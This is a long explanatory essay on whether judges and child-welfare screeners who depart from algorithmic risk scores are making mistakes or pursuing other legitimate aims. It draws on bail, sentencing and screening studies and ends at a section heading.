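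Some judges may spare a young person because they expect prison to turn an impressionable 20-year-old into a worse criminal. That is a factual prediction, and it may be wrong. Among defendants under 23, as among defendants in general, harsher sentences appeared to go with less reoffending, though there were too few young defendants to be sure. A judge who spares young people to prevent later crime may therefore be mistaken. But if the judge spares them because they deserve less punishment, figures on reoffending can't show that the judge is wrong.

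The leniency closely follows a principle that legislators have written into law, so mercy probably explains some of it, but Virginia's records can't show how much.

Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are also reluctant to jail teenagers and young adults before trial, and that Kleinberg and colleagues therefore overestimated how often judges misjudge risk. Later bail studies by Rambachan and by Angelova and colleagues allowed for leniency toward the young, and judges still fell short. Such leniency may therefore account for some apparent errors in bail decisions, but it can't account for all of them.

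### Sentences that protect the judge

Consistently departing from what the risk calls for can also benefit the decision maker. Since July 2001, Virginia has used a separate score for people convicted of sexual offenses. A high score raises the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, and a low score leaves the range unchanged. The state intended the score to allow longer sentences for the most dangerous offenders.

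After courts adopted the score, sentences for rape instead became about 24 percent shorter on average, and people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison. Judges were paying attention to the score, since offenders just above the first cutoff got longer sentences than those just below it. Greater leniency toward people with low scores must have outweighed the added harshness toward people with high ones.

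This is hard to explain as judges learning that they had overestimated the danger, because the score ranks offenders against each other and contains no information about how dangerous they are as a group. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gives judges political cover, since they can point to it if someone they release reoffends. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

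If the political cover explanation is right, some of the earlier sentences were longer than the judges themselves thought necessary. The bail judges who became stricter after a released defendant was arrested for a violent crime may have had the same motive. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the evidence for it consists of interviews and a before-and-after comparison. It is still a reason not to assume that an unmeasured aim must be public-spirited.

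### A child-protection hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, takes calls about suspected child abuse and neglect. The law requires the county to investigate some allegations, including sexual abuse. For the rest, which mostly concern neglect, a screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016, a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score.

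*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the two models in the first version of the screening tool. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Both used county records, such as those on earlier child-protection cases, crime, mental health treatment and public assistance. The screener saw a single number from 1 to 20, the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. If the foster care score was 18 or more, the default was to investigate, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to do otherwise.

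Neither measured target is abuse or neglect itself. Whether someone reports a child again depends partly on who is watching the family, and whether the child enters foster care depends partly on the county's own investigators and the courts.

Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed screeners at work. They concluded that the screeners considered each report as a whole and were trying to achieve "fundamentally different outcomes" from those the tool predicts. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) lists factors besides the score that bear on a screener's decision, such as what the caller said, whether the county has recently investigated the family, and how many investigations the county's staff can carry out.

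GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study by one of Cheng's co-authors, describes a worker who looked through the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said that somebody's time in prison ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today."

The worker's statement could be about aims. A screener who wants to know whether a child is in danger now may reasonably ignore an old prison sentence, even if it helps predict foster care two years later. But the worker may have meant that old prison sentences don't help predict future harm to a child, which is a claim about risk that data could disprove. An interviewer would have to ask which outcome the worker had in mind to know which was meant.

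Some overrides may come from distrust of the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarizes the interviews that Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues conducted for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Screeners had little information about how the tool worked, and they considered it unreliable because it behaved in ways they didn't expect. They made a game of working out together what affected the score. A screener who overrides a score because it seems wrong may have the same aim as the tool's designers.

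### When the score was wrong

Some scores were wrong because a software fault after the launch caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, often recording a zero where a family had a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with those the screeners saw.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30 percent of the others. They had not been told about the fault that made some displayed scores wrong, but they could see the county's records and hear what the caller said. They investigated 66 percent of all reports whose displayed score called for an investigation by default, but 57 percent of those whose score had reached that level by mistake.

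Later outcomes suggest that screeners had chosen well. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest. Opening a case is also a human decision, but a different worker makes it after visiting the family.

These overrides are evidence of private information rather than of a different aim. They also show why we can infer little about motives from the number of overrides. A screener might override a score because it is wrong, or because it is accurate but irrelevant to the screener's aim.

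### How overrides changed racial gaps

Cheng and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. After the county sent them better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the corrected figures for reports where workers had a choice.

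| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 58 percent of all children, more than the workers investigated, so the comparison doesn't hold the number of investigations fixed. A higher cutoff would change the racial gap, but the gap was still 11.7 points at the cutoff that triggered an investigation by default. That cutoff flagged 26 percent of all children, including 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children. The choice of cutoff therefore doesn't seem to explain why the workers' gap was so much smaller.

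The blog post leaves open whether workers intended to reduce the gap. If Black parents in the county more often have old criminal records, a screener who ignores such records will narrow the gap without thinking about race.

The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis, judged by the outcomes the tool predicts, the tool alone made the right decision for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. In the corrected analysis, the tool was right for 48.4 percent and the workers for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think these data show which is more accurate. They also doubt the comparison is fair to workers, who may not be trying to predict those outcomes.

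Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, reach a more favorable view of the tool by comparing workers who use it with workers before they had it. They dismiss the idea of the tool deciding alone as theoretical because the county never meant it to. In their data from 2010 to 2020, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely than reports about white children to lead to an investigation before the tool was introduced. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also nearly halved the racial gap in how often the county removed children from their homes within three months.

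Rittenhouse and colleagues found that workers investigated fewer families unnecessarily and missed fewer children who needed help, among both Black and white children. Two of those colleagues, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped develop the tool, which is a reason to want independent confirmation. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who had data for a much shorter period, found no significant change in racial gaps.

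The two comparisons are compatible because the tool may improve workers' decisions, and workers may reduce the racial gaps that the tool would produce on its own. But Rittenhouse and colleagues count errors by whether the county later removed the child, so their results can't show whether workers were better at pursuing some aim that removals don't reflect.

Child injuries are a better test because they don't depend on what the county decides. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a field experiment elsewhere, reported in *Better Together?* (2025), in which access to a risk score reduced the number of children who went to the hospital with injuries. The results suggested that the score let workers concentrate on other important details of the allegation.

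### Signs of a different aim

The first test is whether the departures are systematic. A judge's mood may affect many decisions, but it won't favor 20-year-olds year after year, so noise is an unlikely explanation for a systematic pattern. Such a pattern may still come from prejudice. Among Virginia defendants without the tick, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to grant diversion to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, a systematic difference with no legitimate rationale.

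When many people depart from an algorithm in the same way, that is some evidence that they are pursuing another aim. Stevenson and Doleac looked separately at the half of Virginia's judges whose sentences changed most at the risk score's cutoff. Under these judges, young defendants' sentences rose by about as much as they did statewide, and by much less than strict adherence to the score would have required. So even judges who made heavy use of the score seem to have followed it less when it counted against the young. But people with the same training can also share a mistake, as when emergency doctors rely too heavily on chest pain.

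The departures should also follow a trait that people have a stated reason to care about. Leniency toward the young clearly meets this condition, because the law treated youth as a reason for leniency long before anyone compared judges with a risk score. Virginia's judges were also more lenient toward women and unemployed people. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges may not want to separate mothers from their children, and may sympathize with people who break the law because they are poor. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the pattern, and people can think of a kind motive for almost any pattern.

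The strongest sign that people are pursuing another aim is that they keep departing from what the risk alone would suggest, even after they know the risk. Accurate information should change the decisions of a judge who was lenient by mistake, but it gives a judge who was lenient out of mercy no reason to change. Virginia's judges stayed lenient toward young defendants after they had the risk scores, which seems to favor mercy as the explanation.

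However, people can have a score without knowing the risk. The judges saw a ranking without probabilities, and many gave it little attention. Stevenson and Doleac cite a survey in which only half of the state's judges said they always or almost always considered the score. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and hard to detect in most later years. Allegheny's screeners saw scores as high as 20 or as low as 1, but many doubted that the scores were right. To tell mercy from error, we would need to know whether people who saw and believed the actual probability would still make the same choice.

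## Can an experiment settle whether people were wrong?

Court records can't show what a judge would have done after learning and believing a defendant's true risk. An experiment can come closer, because the researcher controls what people are told. Researchers have given people an algorithm's advice and checked whether they changed their decisions, paid people to pursue a stated goal, and provided a decision aid in randomly chosen real cases.

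### The Philadelphia bail experiment

In 1981, the criminologists John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson ran an experiment with 16 bail judges in Philadelphia. Half of the judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions of how likely each defendant was to fail on release, for example through a new arrest. The other half decided as before, and the two groups handled 1,920 cases in total. The judges with guidelines made the recommended decision much more often, releasing more of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the highest-risk ones.

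Kleinberg and colleagues used this result to address aims on which they had no data, such as concern for defendants' jobs and families. They reasoned that judges would not have used the guidelines if the guidelines had ignored something the judges were already weighing well. Since the judges did use them, Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the judges had not been making the best decisions by their own standards.

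The argument works for two of the judges in the imaginary court with 25 jail places. One wrongly believed that the carers had a 15 percent risk of missing court. This judge would start jailing them if told that the risk is 32 percent. The other already knew the risk and released the carers for their children's sake, so the same advice would change nothing.

But a judge who changes a decision after learning the true risk can still have another aim. Another judge in that court put the carers' risk at 25 percent and counted the extra harm of jailing a carer as equal to 0.10 of a missed court date. On learning that the risk is 32 percent, this judge would jail the carers instead of the 20 percent group. Yet the judge would still spare a carer with a 28 percent risk, because 0.28 − 0.10 is below 0.20. An algorithm that ranks people by risk alone would select that carer for jail ahead of the 20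 percent group. The change shows that the judge's estimate was wrong, but it gives the court no reason to stop considering children.

The experiment covered 1,920 cases, but the researchers randomized only 16 judges, so a few unusually compliant ones could have affected the result. The judges also received a recommended decision along with the prediction behind it, so they may have followed the recommendation without learning anything about risk.

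Evidence suggests that judges change their decisions in response to advice even when the advice is mistaken. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases where someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines. The mistaken recommendations still affected the sentences, but that change can't show that the judges would otherwise have been wrong.

### Advice as cover

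Albright's own study separates the effect of recommendations from the effect of predictions. When someone is arrested in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge, who sets bail within a few minutes. In early 2011, the officer could already tell the judge whether a checklist rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. That June, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk, but the checklist stayed the same. If recommendations matter only because they convey risk, this one should have had no effect on judges who already knew the rating.

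Albright examined about 131,000 cases. Before the law, 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail. Afterward, that share rose 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

She then looked at cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Even before the law, defendants just below the cutoff avoided money bail 6.5 points more often than those just above it, partly because they had a milder label and fewer felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points, so the estimated effect of the recommendation is 6.2 points. That is large relative to the 16 percent of defendants just above the cutoff who avoided money bail.

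The law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which some may have ignored before, so the recommendation may not explain the whole effect. To estimate how often judges had already used the ratings, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80 percent of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is still an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

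A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Judges hardly needed a rating to see that defendants with a minor charge and no risk factors were low-risk, yet the share of these defendants who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges risked when they released defendants. When a released defendant commits a crime, the public can see the mistake, but a judge who followed a recommendation can share the blame with the legislature.

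The data fit this explanation but don't show why judges changed their decisions. Some may have followed the recommendation because departing from it required a reason, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Others may have thought the law expressed what the public wanted and that they should comply. In each case, judges would have changed their decisions without revising their estimates of risk, which is enough to undermine the inference from Philadelphia.

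A recommendation that shields judges from blame could still improve their decisions. If Kentucky's judges had been requiring money bail mainly to protect themselves, as some of Virginia's judges may have done with long sentences, the recommendation freed them to do what they already thought best. In that case, their earlier decisions could be criticized for self-protection rather than bad prediction.

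### When departing from advice is costly

A recommendation can also lead people away from the choice they think best. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who faces worse personal consequences for a mistake if it went against the algorithm's advice. These consequences might be an audit, public criticism or simply a stronger feeling of loss.

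Let *n* be the harm of jailing someone who would have behaved well, and *m* the harm of releasing someone who commits misconduct. Without advice, the judge should release a defendant whose risk is at most

*n* / (*n* + *m*).

If the algorithm recommends jail, and releasing someone who then commits misconduct costs the judge an extra *d*, the cutoff falls to

*n* / (*n* + *m* + *d*).

If *n* is 1, *m* is 3 and *d* is 2, the cutoff falls from 25 percent to about 17 percent. A judge who has considered the advice and still puts a defendant's risk at 20 percent will now jail that defendant, even though the judge's own view of the harms favors release. The court also loses the benefit of whatever the judge noticed in the courtroom, because the judge no longer acts on it.

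McLaughlin and Spiess suggest recommending jail less often when judges are reluctant to overrule the algorithm, or letting it answer "don't know" in close cases. Withholding an uninformative risk score can help for the same reason. They model what happens if *d* is large but don't measure *d* in any court. An experimenter could look for it by varying whether anyone besides the judge will see the recommendation. If judges follow advice less when it is private, fear of blame probably explains part of their compliance.

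Advice may also change how much people care about risk. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen (2021), which found that risk assessments can make people too sensitive to risk at the expense of other things that matter to the decision.

This could mislead a researcher about the judge who knows the carers' true risk. The carers are 12 percentage points riskier than the people the judge jails in their place, and the judge puts the extra harm of jailing a carer at 0.20 of a missed court date. Suppose that seeing a risk score for every defendant makes missed court dates feel twice as bad to the judge. The difference in risk then counts for 0.24, which is more than the extra harm of jailing a carer, so the judge starts jailing carers. To a researcher, this looks just like a judge correcting a mistake about risk. The change in behavior also can't show whether the judge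 gave court appearances too little weight before or gives them too much now because the score distracts from the children.

A better version of the Philadelphia experiment would have judges estimate each defendant's risk before and after seeing the algorithm's prediction. Some judges would see only the prediction, and others would also see a recommendation. If judges revise their estimates and then their decisions, a prediction mistake is a good explanation. If their decisions change while their estimates stay the same, the change has some other cause.

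### Telling people what counts

In a laboratory, researchers can remove some of the doubt about people's aims by assigning them a goal. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) set out what participants need to know before a researcher can call their decisions flawed. Participants must know which choices they have, which outcomes are possible and how each combination of choice and outcome will be scored. They also need enough information to work out how likely each outcome is. These requirements are met if a perfectly rational person could find the best choice from what the experimenter provided.

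Researchers should then compare people's choices with that best choice, not with the outcome. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry.

Hullman and colleagues give the example of people who use an AI's prediction to decide whether to book a flight. Booking scores 0.5 if the flight is on time and −1 if it is delayed. Declining scores −0.5 if the flight is on time and 0.8 if it is delayed. If the chance of a delay is *p*, booking scores 0.5 − 1.5*p* on average and declining scores −0.5 + 1.3*p*. Booking is therefore better when *p* is below 1/2.8, or about 36 percent.

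Suppose the experimenter doesn't reveal the scores. A participant might reasonably try to be right as often as possible, and so book whenever the chance of a delay is below 50 percent. If the chance is 40 percent, the participant books and the researcher records an error, even though the participant judged the risk correctly and only guessed the wrong aim. This is omitted-payoff bias in reverse, because the researcher knows the payoff and the participant doesn't.

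Stating the scores isn't always enough. Suppose the AI predicts that a flight will be delayed, and participants know that it is right for 80 percent of delayed flights and 80 percent of flights that aren't delayed. If half of all flights are delayed, the chance that this one will be is 80 percent. If only a tenth are delayed, the chance is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31 percent. A participant who doesn't know how common delays are can't tell whether to follow the AI, so a researcher can't fairly say the participant trusted it too much or too little.

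Many published studies fail this test. Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. The standard applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Seven gave participants enough information in every version of the experiment, three did so only in some versions, and 25 didn't in any. The other four didn't report enough detail to tell. Only seven of the 39 used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyze their choices.

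The sample is several years old, and most studies were each classified by only one researcher, so the exact count could be different today or with other reviewers. The studies that failed are still useful, because a randomized experiment can show that people give more correct answers with an AI than without it. But if the people without the AI never had the chance to work out what the researcher wanted, the experiment can't show that they were biased.

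### When professionals would reject the goal

Telling participants what they will be paid for makes their mistakes easier to identify, but it also replaces the aims that made their original decisions hard to judge. Suppose a researcher shows bail judges old case files and pays them for every missed court date they prevent. If a judge who releases carers in court jails them on paper, the judge evidently knows they are risky, so mercy is a likely reason for releasing them in court. If the judge releases them on paper too, the judge may have misjudged the risk or may be unwilling to jail a parent even in an exercise.

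A low score in this exercise would show that the judge is bad at preventing missed court dates, or doesn't want to do it for any amount of money. It wouldn't show that the judge makes bad decisions in court, where the judge also cares about children. The same goes for experiments that pay doctors only for correct diagnoses, or child-protection screeners only for predicting foster care.

Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that people have goals in real life that are hard to recreate in a laboratory. For example, people may vote to feel like good citizens. They also discuss the "value collapse" criticism, that giving people one clear set of values to aim for can suppress differences worth keeping. They reply that leaving the task vague doesn't solve this, because people guessing what an experimenter wants aren't showing their real values. That is a good defense of clear instructions, but it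 doesn't make the experimenter's goal the right one for a court.

One promising option is to specify how people's predictions will be scored and leave the decisions to them. Hullman and colleagues recommend asking for probabilities and using a proper scoring rule, which gives people the best average score if they report what they believe. For example, the penalty could be the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a missed court date as 1 and an appearance as 0. Someone who believes the risk is 30 percent and says so expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Saying 50 percent would raise the expected penalty to 0.25.

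A researcher could ask each judge for a probability in this way and then let them decide the case by their own standards. A judge who puts the carers' risk at 15 percent is making a prediction mistake, while one who correctly says 32 percent and still releases them has another aim. Essex County judges who wrote down forecasts in the 1970s came close to this, and their forecasts were poor.

Judges might estimate risk more carefully in an experiment than during a five-minute hearing, and they might jail people more readily when no real person goes to jail. But the experiment doesn't require judges to accept that missed court dates are all that matters.

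### Randomizing the aid in real cases

Researchers can run an experiment in a real court, where decisions have consequences, by randomizing only whether a judge gets the decision aid. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they gave a judge the results of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in a random half of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, calls the trial the first real-world field experiment of its kind. The Philadelphia experiment had randomly assigned guidelines to judges. Because the Dane County trial randomized by case instead, differences between judges can't explain its results.

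The tool uses nine factors covering a defendant's age and criminal history to score their risk of missing court, committing any new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula then combines the scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go free without depositing any money.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use the trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone. They call a decision an error if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then commits misconduct, or requires cash bail from someone who would have behaved well with a signature bond. The cost of a set of decisions is

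errors of leniency + *ℓ* × errors of harshness,

where *ℓ* is how bad needless cash bail is compared with misconduct. Researchers can repeat the comparison for any value of *ℓ* instead of choosing one for the court.

Nobody can observe how people who had to pay cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond. Randomly splitting cases into two halves, one where the judge has the tool and one where the judge doesn't, still allows a comparison, because both halves should contain the same share of people who would have behaved well with a signature bond. If fewer of these people get signature bonds in one half, more of them must be facing needless cash bail there.

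Suppose that, without the tool, the judge gives signature bonds to 75 of every 100 defendants, of whom 15 miss court and 60 attend. With the tool, the judge gives them to 70, of whom 11 miss court and 59 attend. The tool prevents four missed court dates but leads to one more needless cash bail, because one fewer person who would have attended receives a signature bond. The judge does better with the tool if a needless cash bail is less than four times as bad as a missed court date. We can conclude this without knowing the total number of needless cash bails in either case.

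This reasoning requires that the tool affect defendants' behavior only through the judge's decision, so defendants mustn't know whether the judge saw the recommendation. It also requires that recommendations in one case not affect the judge's decisions in others. If the judge learned from the tool and applied the lessons in cases without it, the trial would understate the tool's effect.

### Comparing the judge with the tool alone

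The tool never decided a case in the trial, but its recommendation is known for every case. The table compares these recommendations with the judge's decisions in 1,891 cases.

| Decision and recommendation | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
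| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The judge and the tool made the same errors where they agreed, so only their disagreements matter for comparing them. Among these, the outcome is missing only when the judge required cash bail and the tool would not have. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the tool's best and worst possible results for those cases.

In the half without the tool, the judge chose a signature bond against the tool's recommendation in 195 cases. Suppose, for illustration, that 39 of these defendants missed court. The tool's recommendation would have been right for those 39 and too harsh for the other 156. In another 89 cases, the judge required cash bail and the tool would not have. The most favorable assumption for the tool is that all 89 would have come to court without cash bail. The tool would then have made 39 fewer errors of leniency than the judge and 67 more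 errors of harshness (156 − 89). Even so, it does worse than the judge if needless cash bail is more than 39/67, or about 0.58, times as bad as a missed court date. If needless cash bail is less bad than that, the result depends on how many of the 89 would have come to court without it.

### What happened in Dane County

The judge agreed with the tool about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, a change unlikely to be due to chance. By the reasoning applied to Philadelphia, this would suggest that the judge had been making mistakes. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear improvement in the judge's decisions. The share of errors was about the same with and without the tool, and neither errors of leniency nor errors of harshness changed by a statistically significant amount. The conclusion is therefore the same whether someone counts only misconduct, only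 needless cash bail, or both equally.

When both kinds of error counted equally, the judge, with or without the tool's help, was better than the tool alone at classifying who would miss court and who would be arrested for a violent crime. Following the tool alone would have meant requiring cash bail from too many people who would have behaved well. A large language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested in place of the tool also did worse than the judge. They present all these results as an illustration of their method because they had only interim data from the trial.

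This result differs from those of the New York and mid-Atlantic bail studies, in which algorithms beat most judges. Those studies compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, whereas in Dane County the tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases and the judge alone required it in about 25 percent. When misconduct is rare and both kinds of error count equally, the harsher decision maker is likely to score worse even if it predicts well.

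An extreme example shows how much this can matter. Suppose five of every 100 defendants would be arrested for a violent crime if everyone got a signature bond, which is close to the rate recorded in the trial. A tool that requires cash bail from 36 people, including all five, makes 31 errors, all of them needless cash bail. A judge who requires cash bail from 25 people and misses all five makes 30 errors, 25 of needless cash bail and five of leniency, so the judge has fewer errors than the tool. But if needless cash bail counts as half as bad as a violent crime, the tool's errors add up to 15.5 and the judge's to 17.5, so the tool does better.

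Few people think needless cash bail is as bad as a violent crime, so the violent-crime result that weights them equally is little help in deciding which decision-maker a court should prefer. The tool's recommendations also reflect a local policy about how much risk to accept, so some of its disagreements with the judge may be about how strict to be rather than who is dangerous.

### Harms that differ from person to person

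Varying *ℓ* allows for disagreement about how bad needless cash bail is, but every value of *ℓ* treats it as equally bad for everyone. In the court with 25 jail places, the judge who spares the carers makes 13 errors of leniency and needlessly jails 20 people. The algorithm makes 10 errors of leniency and needlessly jails 17. The judge makes more errors of both kinds, and so has a higher loss for every value of *ℓ*. Yet the judge's decisions are better if the extra harm of jailing a carer is more than 0.12 times the harm of a missed court date.

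The method also counts cash bail as correct whenever the defendant would have committed misconduct with a signature bond, even if cash bail wouldn't have prevented it. Some defendants pay bail and still miss court. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that an earlier framework by Imai and colleagues separates people whose misconduct the judge could prevent from those who would commit it either way, but that this framework needs stronger assumptions. Ben-Michael and colleagues' analysis also leaves out other conditions the judge could set, such as drug testing or an order to stay away from someone.

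In a randomized trial, researchers could go beyond court records and track whether defendants kept their jobs and whether their children stayed at home. They could then compare cases in which the judge had the tool with cases in which the judge did not. This would show whether giving the judge the tool affected families, without anyone having to guess the judge's motives. People would still have to decide how many missed court dates to accept in order to keep one child at home.

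## Which unmeasured aims are legitimate?

Suppose an experiment shows that a judge accurately estimates the risk of defendants who care for children, but releases them for the children's sake. Another judge may estimate risk just as accurately and still jail Black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants. Both judges do worse on missed court dates because they are also pursuing another aim. Evidence that a judge has such an aim doesn't establish whether a court should respect it.

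### Permitted, forbidden and self-serving aims

Some aims, such as mercy, are part of the decision-maker's job. In December 2026, New York began letting judges give a sentence below the legal minimum if prosecutors agree, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *Hochul signs law giving judges more flexibility in criminal sentencing* (2026). Under a tool scored on reoffending, a lighter sentence would count as a failure whenever the person offended again, even though the law allows it. A sentencing judge may also weigh blame, and punish the organizer of a burglary more than the lookout even if both are equally likely to reoffend. A doctor may leave a high-risk patient untested if the patient understands the danger and refuses the test.

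Whether an aim is legitimate can depend on the decision-maker's role. Arnold and colleagues note that bail judges should not assess guilt or punishment. A judge who jails a defendant before trial as punishment is pursuing an aim that is legitimate only after a conviction.

Racial preference is a forbidden aim. Bail judges may not discriminate by race, whether out of hostility or because race helps predict risk. A judge who jailed Black defendants more readily because their average risk was higher would be breaking the law, even if this prevented more missed court dates.

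Other aims serve the decision maker. Arnold and colleagues add that bail judges should ignore the political consequences of their decisions, though this can be hard. *Bail reform remains major issue in NY governor's race* (Fanelli, 2026) describes a man who was out on bail for drug charges when he fired at a police officer while fleeing a deadly robbery. He was later found guilty of murder, and cases like his became a talking point in the campaign. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant to avoid blame for the next such case takes away the defendant's freedom for the judge's own protection. Saving effort can be self-serving too, as when a doctor near the end of a shift skips a test to avoid staying late.

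### Four tests

The obvious test is whether the law permits the aim. New York's bail rule allows a bail judge to jail someone for only one reason, the risk that they will miss a court date. The rule was in force long before 2019, according to New York Focus' *Hochul’s New Bail Reform Plan Would Reverse Decades-Old Protections* (2023). An advantage of this test is that elected legislators, rather than judges, choose the aims.

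The law can change while a court's conduct stays the same. Justice Department regulations under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money, once prohibited practices that fell harder on one race without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. Arnold and colleagues cite Title VI as a possible basis for applying that standard to state and local courts. The Justice Department rescinded those parts of its regulations on December 10, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The same release practices could have violated the regulations on December 9 and complied with them a day later.

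We can also ask whether the person could state the reason publicly. New York's 2020 bail reforms require judges to make individual determinations on the record, according to the New York City Bar Association (2023). A judge can say in open court that a defendant's son would have nobody at home, and a prosecutor can dispute it, but few judges would say that they were worried about press coverage.

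This test catches self-serving aims well if people are honest, but they can state one reason and act on another. When New Yorkers debated detention for dangerousness in the 1960s and 1970s, its supporters argued that judges already used high bail to covertly detain people they thought dangerous. They said an open rule would at least allow a candid debate (NYU Law, 2017).

Consistency is a test of a judge's aims that is harder to fake. A judge who spares one carer for the child's sake should spare others in the same position. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 22,000 bail cases before 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, while different magistrates did so only about 55 percent of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases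 involving people aged 24 or younger. If one of them was being merciful to the young, the other evidently wasn't, and whether a young defendant was released depended on which of them was on duty.

An outsider with only the court's data can easily misapply this test, because a decision that looks arbitrary in the data may have a good reason behind it. Depending on the magistrate, 2 to 33 percent of decisions didn't fit any good simple model of that magistrate's behavior. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these, and every decision in the sample involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or details of the case that the data left out.

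A decision rule can be consistent and still be bad. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, give the example of a coach who always picks runners by the color of their sneakers. The rule is consistent, but it doesn't help the coach find fast runners. A judge who was equally harsh to every Black defendant would also be consistent.

The remaining test is acceptance by the people affected, but it is hard to decide who they are. The Post-Journal's *Poll* (2023) reported strong support among New York voters for giving judges more discretion over bail, and a Newsday editorial puts the share in a Siena poll at about 72 percent. But most voters will never appear before a bail judge. A defendant, the defendant's child and a possible victim have more at stake, and they may want opposite things. Hardly anyone accepts being jailed, so acceptance is more useful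 for judging a general rule than a single decision.

### When the law and the public disagree

Two of these tests conflict in New York's bail law. According to Vital City's *A Confusing Mess*, the public assumes that bail exists to protect the community, as the other 49 states and the federal government explicitly provide. New York's legislature has let judges consider more and more factors related to dangerousness, while maintaining that bail's only purpose is to make sure people return to court.

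A defendant may be almost certain to come to court but fairly likely to hurt someone first. Jailing him would probably satisfy most voters, but New York law does not recognize protecting the public as a purpose. The Republican candidate for governor campaigned in 2026 for a standard based on dangerousness, as Fanelli reports in *Blakeman touts 'dangerousness standard' in setting bail, claiming crime is up* (2026). The civil liberties group NYCLU opposes such a standard, pointing out that after a 1984 federal law let judges consider dangerousness, the share of people held before trial in the federal system rose from 24 percent to 64 percent by 2010. Other changes may explain part of the rise, but it suggests why the people a new standard would jail might not accept it.

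The law is a better guide than the polls for a judge deciding a case. A judge who followed the polls would be using a power nobody had granted, and defendants couldn't know in advance what would count against them. Legislators are in a different position, because the fact that a bail law is in force doesn't justify it.

Concern for a carer's children raises the same conflict. A judge could state this concern openly and apply it to every carer, and many people would probably approve, but New York's narrow rule doesn't let judges consider it. That is a good argument for changing the rule, but a weak one for letting each judge decide whether to follow it.

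### Unequal release at equal risk

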